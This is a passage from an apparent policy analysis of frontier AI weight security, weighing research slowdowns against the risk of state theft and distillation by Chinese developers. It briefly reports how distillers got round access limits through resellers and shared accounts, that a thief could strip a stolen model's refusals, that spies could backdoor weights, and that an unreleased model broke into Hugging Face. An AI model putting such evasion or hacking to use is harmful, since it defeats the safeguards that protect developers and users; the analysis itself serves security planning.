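Stolen weights would also give the thief the results of a training run it might struggle to carry out itself. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-5 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a leading Chinese model of late 2025, it estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴, which is about a sixteenth of the GPT-5 figure.

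Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Assuming the campus ran at 40 percent of its peak speed, training GPT-5 would occupy all of it for about 24 days, and training Grok 4 for about six months. A thief could spend that time improving the stolen model instead. This matters more now than a few years ago because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

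A rival can also use the stolen model to generate training data for its own models, and the developer can't cut off its access. The weights let the rival see the model's hidden reasoning and the probability it assigns to every possible next word, which are more useful for training a new model than finished answers are.

The stolen weights file gives some clues to the developer's methods but doesn't include the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments. To build a successor, the thief would still have to work out most of those methods, while the developer is already training one.

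### What the chips allow

Running one copy of a frontier model takes little hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Stored at four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100 chips. The model needs more memory to run, so suppose it uses 32 chips and writes 2,000 tokens a second in total, enough for 40 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each.

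On those assumptions, the whole Horinger campus could run about 100,000 agents, with no chips left for experiments. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's computing power at roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's, the world's largest AI data center. An American developer with a site like Colossus 2 could therefore run about 1.4 million agents on the same model.

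The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article on Epoch's analysis. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

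China can't quickly close this gap with its own factories. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In congressional testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an IFP estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of American production. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

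Smuggled chips make China's position somewhat better than these figures suggest. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, nearly nine times the 170 megawatts that Epoch estimates for Horinger's computing equipment. Epoch bases its national shares on customs records, which could miss some of those chips.

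A shortage of chips limits some uses of a stolen model much more than others. Automating research takes vast numbers of agents plus chips for their experiments, so a rival with a seventh of the computing power would get much less research out of the same model. Designing a weapon or planning cyberattacks might take only a few hundred copies. Writing training data also takes little computing power. At the assumed speed, 3,200 chips would produce ten billion tokens in about 14 hours. The compute limit is therefore a good reason to think one theft wouldn't let China overtake the United States, but it doesn't show that the theft would do little harm.

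### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, put the gap at about eight months in spring 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five fields, such as cybersecurity and mathematics. To combine the results, it used a method devised for school exams, treating the models as students and the tasks as questions. The chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

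On CAISI's final scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own test results imply a gap of only about two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. Its figure is also close to the independent one from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single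 score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | The same, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
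| Epoch AI | The same for cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows on open-weight models come from Epoch AI and from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They are relevant to China because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Stanford University's AI Index gives a very different impression. According to Caixin Global (2026), it found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. But a gap in scores doesn't measure lead time. If the best models all score near the top of a test, a few percentage points can hide many months of progress.

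The gap between American and Chinese models may now be growing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November 2026, and that American developers were also restricting Chinese companies' access to their models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

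### How fast the advantage fades

If a Chinese laboratory had stolen GPT-5 on the day of its release in August 2025, it would have gained a lead of eight months. By April 2026, DeepSeek had a model of about the same capability whose weights anybody could download, so the stolen weights would have been worth almost nothing.

If the rival is *G* months behind and needs *A* months to copy the weights and get them running, its gap shrinks from *G* to *A*. Its own models keep improving at the frontier's pace, so after *t* more months the stolen model's advantage over them is *G* − *A* − *t*. A rival that was eight months behind and needed two months would gain six months of capability, and its own models would catch up with the stolen one six months later.

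| Gap without theft | Gain if copying and setup take 2 months | Gain if they take 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |

A gain of a given number of months lasts only that many months, so a state does better if it can steal repeatedly. If it got a new model running every six months, each two months old, its gap would swing between two and eight months, averaging five instead of eight. That would be more like the steady stream of documents East Germany received than a single theft.

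The formula leaves out what the rival does with the stolen model while the lead lasts. If the model made the rival's own research 20 percent faster for six months, the rival would gain 1.2 months of progress that it would keep after the advantage from the weights themselves ran out. This lasting gain is small today, but it would grow as models take over more of the research.

A cap on outgoing data is also more useful when the advantage from stolen weights is short-lived. Under a cap of about 380 kilobits per second, a thief would need eight months to copy out one terabyte, which is the useful part of a 10-terabyte model by RAND's rule. By then, a rival that had been eight months behind would have its own models that could do as much as the stolen one. RAND's SL4 cap is a third of that rate.

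### Distillation needs no break-in

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

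The companies allegedly got around American restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers and unofficial resellers known as transfer stations, and by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. When one route stopped working, their software switched to another. They asked the models to show their reasoning. The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' development and say it makes building a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't say how many months or dollars it saves.

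The evidence that the campaigns happened is stronger than the evidence about which models they helped. The advisory says that DeepSeek used material from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

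Other American assessments agree that distillation matters a great deal. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data. The America First Policy Institute argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that without distillation, the American lead might be far larger than seven months. It notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and thinks a regular cycle of copying explains this better than independent innovation.

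That argument is plausible but not decisive, because published research and shared open software would also produce a fairly steady lag, and nobody has measured how wide the gap would be without distillation. Anthropic, which is both a victim and a competitor, likewise argues that tighter limits on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028.

Distillation weakens the case for guarding weights alone. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and that distillation gets around those defenses because it doesn't require access to the weights. Distillation also uses the victim's chips to generate the data, whereas a thief with stolen weights has to use its own. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distill them from its model. If a developer spends billions of dollars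 on SL5 but keeps selling answers to disguised competitors, those competitors will still stay fairly close behind.

Rivals who train on a model's outputs will still lack some of what its weights contain. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the advisory says Moonshot had trained partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent overall on cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. One of the tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A customer gets few examples of such work from an American model that refuses to do it, but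 a thief with the weights could remove the refusals and use the model's full ability.

Stolen weights also become more valuable as distillation gets harder. If the current restrictions widen the gap from eight months to twelve, a theft that takes two months would gain the rival ten months instead of six.

### Know-how, staff and free models

A rival can also get the methods behind a model by hacking documents, recruiting spies or hiring the developer's former employees, and securing weights alone does little to prevent this. Hiring is often legal, and the new employees can help apply what they know. If better algorithms still halved the computing power needed for the same performance every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a year of these improvements would let the rival get about 2.8 times as much from the same chips. That would be a large gain for a country with a seventh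 of America's computing power.

Open-weight models lower the value of stolen weights for everybody else, because a smaller state or a criminal group can wait about four months and download something comparable for free. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days, EconoTimes reports, though it remained 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models on another index. Open-weight models are already good enough to be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe how Epoch's researchers had Z.AI's GLM 5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser offline, and it broke into each for about $1,000 without human help.

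A developer could reasonably conclude that a model already on sale isn't worth protecting at SL5, because rivals can distill it and an open-weight equivalent will probably appear within months.

### Models kept from the public

Developers now often withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, and nobody has published an open-weight equivalent. A rival that wants it has to steal the weights, or steal the methods and repeat the work.

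Stealing a developer's unreleased internal model would also close a wider gap than the published ones. CAISI and Epoch compare models that somebody outside the developer can test. If the internal model is four months ahead of the public one, a rival eight months behind the public model is 12 months behind the internal one.

A stolen model could produce a lasting gain in AI research, and the best internal models are the most useful for that research. The value of guarding weights is therefore concentrated in a few files at a few companies, and guarding most other weights has modest value. A developer that restricts a model for six months and then sells it worldwide needs the strictest protection mainly during those six months.

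### The record of known thefts

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The Meta and Mistral leaks of 2023 and 2024 came from people outside the companies who had legitimately received the files. The cases American agencies and the House committee described in 2026 mainly concern distillation. However, the committee's report has a classified annex, so the public version may leave out thefts the government knows about.

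Thefts of know-how are better documented. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. A newspaper made the breach public more than a year later. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while preparing to work for companies in China.

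A theft of weights could also have gone unnoticed, as the loss of the CIA's hacking tools did for about a year. Even a sudden improvement in the thief's public models might not reveal the theft, because outside experts would probably attribute the improvement to distillation.

The lack of confirmed thefts should therefore change estimates only a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 20 percent chance that such a theft would be public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the 30 percent only to about 26 percent. Experts still take the threat seriously. Leaders from industry, government and civil society who ranked the field's needs for *AI Security Priorities* put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance.

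## Does the slowdown cost more lead than theft would?

A developer that tightens its security is certain to lose some of its lead, while one that doesn't may lose nothing or may lose most of its lead in a single theft. Both losses can be measured in months, so we can compare them with simple arithmetic.

Security rules shorten a developer's lead by *s* × *H* + *D* months, where *s* is the research slowdown, *H* is the number of months the developer works under the rules, and *D* is any time it loses setting them up. The rules also save an expected Δ*p* × *g* × *L* months of lead, where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of theft during those *H* months, *g* is the share of the lead that a theft would erase, and *L* is the lead in months.

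If security slows development by 12 percent, the middle case among the earlier illustrations, for a year with no setup delay, the developer loses 0.12 × 12, or about 1.4 months of lead. If security also cuts the chance of theft by 50 percentage points, for example from 70 percent to 20, and a theft would erase 80 percent of a six-month lead, it prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.8 × 6, or 2.4 months. The developer then keeps about a month more lead than it would without the added security.

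### The break-even slowdown

The largest slowdown worth accepting is 20 percent, which is the 2.4 months divided by the 12 months under the rules. Protecting only the weights causes a 2 percent slowdown, well under that limit. Putting most research behind an air gap causes a 21 percent slowdown, just over the limit, and adding strict compartments raises it to 33 percent. A one-month setup delay would push the air gap further over the limit.

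The result changes if theft gives the rival much less. If *g* is 0.3, security saves only 0.9 months, and the developer loses half a month overall by adopting it. The usual reason for setting *g* so low is that distillation already gives the rival most of what theft would. But the measured gap between American and Chinese models already reflects any gains Chinese developers made from distillation, so lowering *g* for the same reason partly counts those gains twice.

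A low *g* is easier to justify when the thief is slow to copy the file or short of chips. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a future in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing power used for each answer grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the training cost, and running the model on a large scale would cost far more.

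Six months is also a cautious figure for the lead. CAISI measured about eight months, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) suggests that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The table keeps the 50-point cut in the chance of theft and the one-year period.

| Lead | Basis | Saved if *g* = 0.8 | Break-even slowdown, *g* = 0.8 | Break-even slowdown, *g* = 0.3 |
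|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Smallest gap in Epoch AI's range | 1.6 months | 13% | 5% |
| 6 months | Starting case | 2.4 months | 20% | 7.5% |
| 8 months | CAISI, spring 2026 | 3.2 months | 27% | 10% |
| 12 months | Unreleased model, if four months ahead of the public one | 4.8 months | 40% | 15% |
| 18 months | Middle of Anthropic's range | 7.2 months | 60% | 22.5% |

With an eight-month lead, CAISI's estimate, a 12 percent slowdown leaves the developer almost two months ahead if *g* is 0.8 and slightly behind if it is 0.3. A company well ahead of its rivals has more reason to accept the slowdown than one barely ahead.

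### Which input matters most

Because the saving is a product, raising *Δp*, *g* or *L* by a tenth raises it by a tenth. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. The next table changes one input at a time from the starting case, in which the developer gains 1.0 month. The range for the slowdown comes from the earlier illustrations, and the other ranges are rough judgments.

| Input | Low value | Net lead | High value | Net lead |
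|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 2% | +2.2 months | 33% | −1.6 months |
| Cut in the chance of theft | 20 points | −0.5 months | 90 points | +2.9 months |
| Lead | 4 months | +0.2 months | 12 months | +3.4 months |
| Share of lead erased | 0.3 | −0.5 months | 1.0 | +1.6 months |

The slowdown matters most on these ranges, though the chance of theft and the size of the lead matter almost as much. The slowdown is also the easiest to measure, by running timed trials at a mock secure site. Nobody can run a similar test of how often a state succeeds in stealing the weights.

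The starting chance of theft is probably high if a state makes a serious attempt. The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (cited in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 is meant to stop criminals, not governments.

How far security could lower the chance of theft depends partly on who provides it. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner reports one security expert's view that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would require something close to a government project.

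If a private program cuts the chance of theft from 95 percent to 60 percent and the other inputs stay the same, it saves 1.7 months of lead, barely enough to offset a 12 percent slowdown. A government project that cut the chance to 5 percent would save 4.3 months and offset a slowdown of up to 36 percent, but it would probably also cause a larger slowdown than the private program.

A developer should apply the test to each added measure, because a package can save lead overall even if one of its measures loses more than it saves. Suppose protecting only the weights slows research by 2 percent and cuts the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. That saves 1.4 months of lead and loses 0.2. Moving most research behind an air gap then raises the slowdown to 21 percent and cuts the chance of theft by another 30 points. This second step also saves 1.4 months, but it loses 2.3. The two steps together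 still save about 0.4 months on net, but the developer would keep more lead by stopping after the first.

### Losses that fade and losses that last

The formula compares the lead lost on the day of a theft with the lead lost after a year of slower research. The loss from a theft fades, and a theft that erases 4.8 months of lead has no effect after 4.8 months. Averaged over the year, a single early theft reduces the lead by about one month, so cutting its probability by 50 percentage points preserves about half a month on average. The lead lost to the slowdown grows from zero to 1.4 months over the same year and averages 0.7 months, so by this measure security reduces the lead by more than it preserves.

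Repeated theft reverses that. A rival that stole a new model every three months, and had each one running within about five weeks, would never be more than about four months behind. It would trail by an average of 2.7 months instead of six. Cutting the chance of such a series of thefts by 50 percentage points would save an average of 1.65 months of lead, more than twice the lead lost to the slowdown in the first year. In the second year, the slowdown would average 2.2 months, more than the cut would save, if the rival's own pace stayed the same.

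The simple formula works best when the lead matters at one moment. In Aschenbrenner's worst scenario, for example, China steals a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models begin to speed up their own improvement. China then uses it to start the same process, even if it had been far behind.

### When the stolen model does research

Zach Stein-Perlman, writing on AI Lab Watch, estimates that AI as useful as making every employee ten times faster would only about triple its owner's overall progress, because computing power matters more than labor.

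Suppose the leader has a model that triples its pace for six months while the rival continues at the old pace. The lead then grows by two months every month, or 12 in all. If the rival steals the model on the first day but gets only half of the extra speed because it has fewer chips, the lead grows by only six months. The theft therefore erases 4.8 months of lead at once and prevents another six months of growth, for a total loss of 10.8 months. Cutting the probability of theft by 50 percentage points would save an expected 5.4 months of lead.

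Slowing the tripled pace by 12 percent would shorten the lead by 2.2 months over the same period. Slowing it by 19 percent, the figure in the earlier example of automated research, would shorten it by 3.4 months, which would still leave the lab two months further ahead than theft would. This is a much stronger case for SL5 than any based on today's models, but it depends on the rival having enough chips to use what it steals.

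### Sabotage, criminals and safety

Security also protects a developer's lead by preventing sabotage. If corrupted data would set a developer back three months, and security lowered the chance of this by 20 percentage points, it would save another 0.6 months on average. A rival also has easier options than stealing the whole file. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that less ambitious operations could still erase a substantial part of a developer's lead.

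Strong security could, however, push a rival from theft toward attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Rivals keep pace with the project if their espionage works, and may use military force to stop it if their espionage fails. Extreme security would also concentrate the work in a few places, so a single strike would do more damage. The dilemma is less severe when distillation, published research and hired staff keep the rival within eight months even without theft. It would be most severe for the unreleased, self-improving model that SL5 is designed to protect.

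Months of lead over China also don't measure the harm that criminals and smaller states could do with stolen weights. Preventing that harm is mostly a reason for the measures up to SL3. It is a reason for SL5 only to the extent that a major power might lose its stolen copy or pass it on.

The safety argument is the hardest to put into the formula. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would give a reasonable margin to make powerful AI safe, for example by spending an extra six months on research into controlling it. A lead of one or two months would leave no such margin.

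Security could lengthen the lead and still reduce the amount of safety work done. In the starting case, the expected lead is 2.6 months without security and 3.6 months with it. But safety research might run at only 63 percent of its normal speed under strict rules, as in the earlier illustration. A developer that used its whole lead for safety would then get the equivalent of 2.3 months of normal work with security and 2.6 months without it.

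The average lead may be the wrong measure, though. Without security, there is a 70 percent chance that theft cuts the lead to about five weeks. With security, there is an 80 percent chance that the developer keeps a lead of 4.6 months. If safety needs some minimum period without a rival close behind, the developer is much better off with security. It could also relax some security rules for safety researchers once it paused its other work.

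The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to turn new AI into an advantage. If that is right, neither the slowdown nor a single theft of today's models matters much militarily. The argument may be weaker for hacking, where a stolen model could be useful within days.

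### Formal models of the race

The formula assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. The economist Li Gan drops that assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap *G* each month, so the follower's speed is *a* + δ*G*.

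If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests because the follower has steadily less to copy.

Gan took the inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. These inputs imply that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress with a six-month lead, 94 percent with a four-month lead, and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. A fuller version of the model, in which better AI speeds up research, gives 81 percent. All of these shares follow from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured diffusion directly.

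Gan doesn't model the cost of security, but a slowdown can be added to the equations. When the leader slows, the gap narrows, and the follower slows too because it receives less through diffusion. With a six-month lead, a 12 percent slowdown shortens the lead by about 0.7 months in the first year, half of what *s* × *H* gives. The loss never exceeds about 0.9 months, however long the slowdown lasts. The simple formula may therefore overstate the lost lead considerably, especially over several years.

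Security can also reduce diffusion, which gives another way to find the break-even point. If the leader's normal speed is 1, a follower that keeps pace gets 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If security slows the leader to 0.88, the gap stays the same only if the follower also slows to 0.88, so diffusion has to fall to 0.68, a cut of 15 percent. With an eight-month lead, the required cut is 21 percent.

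A program that halved diffusion would offset a research slowdown of about 40 percent with a six-month lead, or 29 percent with an eight-month lead. But securing weights alone would reduce diffusion by much less than half, because the follower has many other sources. If stolen weights supplied a tenth of the diffusion, ending those thefts would offset a slowdown of only 8 percent. This favors also protecting insights and blocking distillation, provided the extra rules don't slow research much more.

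Gan compares the effect of several policies on the catch-up time:

| Policy | Months for the follower to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by 25% | 13.5 |
| Halve diffusion, which stands for algorithmic security | 14.9 |

The table gives an idea of how much a longer lead might reduce the risk, but it doesn't show that security is a better investment than limits on chips, because the interventions differ in size. In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader, spent on safety research, lowers it to 29 percent. Halving diffusion lets the leader pause for about 15 months without losing its place, and the chance falls to 18 percent. These percentages depend on assumed risks and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

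In the constant-speed version of the model, a follower six months behind overtakes the leader only if the leader slows by more than 80 percent and stays that slow. Even the harshest illustrative security regime, which slows progress by a third, would shorten the lead but not eliminate it.

Secrecy makes racing more rewarding, an effect the months-of-lead formula leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models competing developers that share the risk of a catastrophe. In its model, three racing developers cross the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69. If every developer published its findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own, since none could get ahead by speeding up. Real developers are unlikely to publish everything, and a rival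 state might use the findings without slowing down.

Hidden progress can also undermine agreements to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models developers whose internal capabilities become visible to others only after a delay. A longer delay gives a developer more time to break a deal before anyone can respond. Tight security would tend to lengthen the delay, unless developers let inspectors in.

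War games offer weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all their games. This shows that players find theft an obvious move, but not how often a real state would succeed at it.

### Lock down now or prepare to?

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for locking down early. He accepts that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt a single company competing with its domestic rivals. But he argues that the country as a whole is clearly better off keeping 90 percent of its speed as an advantage than keeping none of it, "with everything instantly stolen."

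That comparison assumes that theft is certain and complete. Under the starting case's weaker assumptions, his 10 percent slowdown loses 1.2 months of lead a year and security saves 2.4, so the conclusion still holds. If a theft erases only 30 percent of the lead, security saves 0.9 months and the conclusion no longer holds.

Some people believe that theft is already close to certain. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls every frontier American developer "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). If spies are already inside, new security measures help little unless the company also finds the spies. The steady gap of seven or eight months is some evidence against nightly downloads, although a chip shortage could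 also have kept Chinese developers from making better use of them.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner worried more about the theft of algorithmic insights than the theft of weights. He wrote that stealing weights didn't matter much yet, but that the methods for future models were already being developed and could be worth as much to China as having ten times the computing power or more. Some secrecy of this kind slows research very little. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong and had nothing to check it against, and the German program turned to heavy water instead. The German program had other problems, so one unpublished result can't explain its failure. But keeping the result out of journals barely slowed the American program, since Fermi's own colleagues still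 had it.

He also points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could reportedly give away a firm's whole advantage. Their example shows that a private company can protect ideas from competitors, but it is weaker evidence that one could protect them from a state willing to plant staff for years.

Stein-Perlman also worries about theft but thinks strong security isn't necessary yet. He thinks a company would need SL5 by the time AI makes its employees about ten times as productive. Without it, a company that slowed down for safety would soon fall behind whoever had stolen its models. Preparing in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, so he wants companies to start now on the parts that AI won't be able to speed up later.

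Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both recommend much the same thing: starting now on the parts that take a long time to prepare, and leaving the rules off until they are needed. The formula supports waiting, because each month under a 12 percent slowdown reduces the lead by 0.12 months. Over two years, permanent SL5 would reduce the lead by 2.9 months, compared with 0.7 months if it were switched on only for the last six months. Nevo's proposed IFP pilot sites could also be used in an emergency to protect a model that turns out to be critical only after training.

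The plan takes three to six months to switch on, and the weights would stay exposed during that time. The company therefore has to decide before it is sure that it needs the plan, and while its competitors are still working at full speed. Insights stolen before the switch would keep their value afterward, so the plan suits weights, whose value fades within months, better than it suits the methods behind them.

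*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps to bring that contest about. If so, a crash security program could lead China to try harder to steal weights, which would offset part of the program's reduction in theft. Aschenbrenner's hope depends on China not escalating this way. He thinks China probably hasn't committed its most extreme resources yet, so American security only has to stay ahead of how hard China is actually trying.

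Others doubt that the security would work. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right about top-priority state operations, Δ*p* is close to zero. Some security practitioners add that the isolation and supplier rules needed to stop a state would effectively shut a developer down, and that developers who ignored the rules would take its position. A year-long shutdown would lose the developer 12 months of lead, more than the roughly eight that a theft could erase.

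The shutdown claim is fairly convincing for a company that has to serve customers, because nobody has built the sealed device it would need to serve them at SL5. The claim is too strong for in-house research. The Manhattan Project worked under comparable rules and, even by Szilard's pessimistic estimate, ran at about two thirds of its possible speed.

Skeptics would rather have companies prepare for the damage after a theft, because a company that believes its weights are safe has little reason to prepare. That preparation is worth doing at any security level, and a company can do it while also adopting the protections that slow research least. If guarding the weights alone slowed research by 2 percent and cut the chance of theft by only 10 points, it would still save about half a month of lead while losing a quarter of a month.

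## Do American and Chinese developers carry the same burden?

The comparison between slowdown and theft assumed that the rival keeps working at its usual pace while the American developer slows down. That is a fair description of China for now, because its leading developers publish many of their best models and don't need to guard weights they give away.

A follower also has less to lose from theft. A Chinese developer could gain months of capability from a stolen American model. An American developer that is already ahead might learn a useful method by stealing a Chinese model, but it would gain no general capability. Methods that save chips could be the most valuable, because Chinese engineers have had to work with few chips and American companies could apply the savings to many more.

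### What Chinese developers publish

On July 27, 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, along with a technical report and the main infrastructure it had used for training. The model ranked third in one independent comparison, behind two closed American models, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). A week later Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, 2026). DeepSeek had published the weights of V4 in the spring, and Z.AI published those of GLM-5.3 in October.

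On Alibaba's schedule, SL5 would have protected Qwen3.8-Max for about a week after its launch. Alibaba also keeps a new model private while it finishes and tests it, and a thief could gain that much of a head start. That risk justifies some protection, but not years of construction to reach SL5.

The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI have closed models as well as open ones, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is holding back a stronger model than the ones it releases.

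Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives several reasons why Chinese companies publish their model weights. Open models attract investors, talented staff and foreign users. Chinese companies are also short of chips, which makes it hard to serve customers while training the next model. Customers who download a model run it on their own machines. An American company with plenty of chips earns its money by selling access, so it would lose far more by publishing its weights.

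Releasing weights openly doesn't remove the risk of sabotage. Xinhua reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year. A spy who planted a backdoor in the weights before release would reach a great many users, so even a company that gives its model away has to control who can alter it.

### Steps toward closing the best models

China's commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in early summer 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, reports that the limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers of basic open tools would only file a notice, more advanced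 technology would face a security review, and companies would have to keep the most sensitive models off the internet or inside China.

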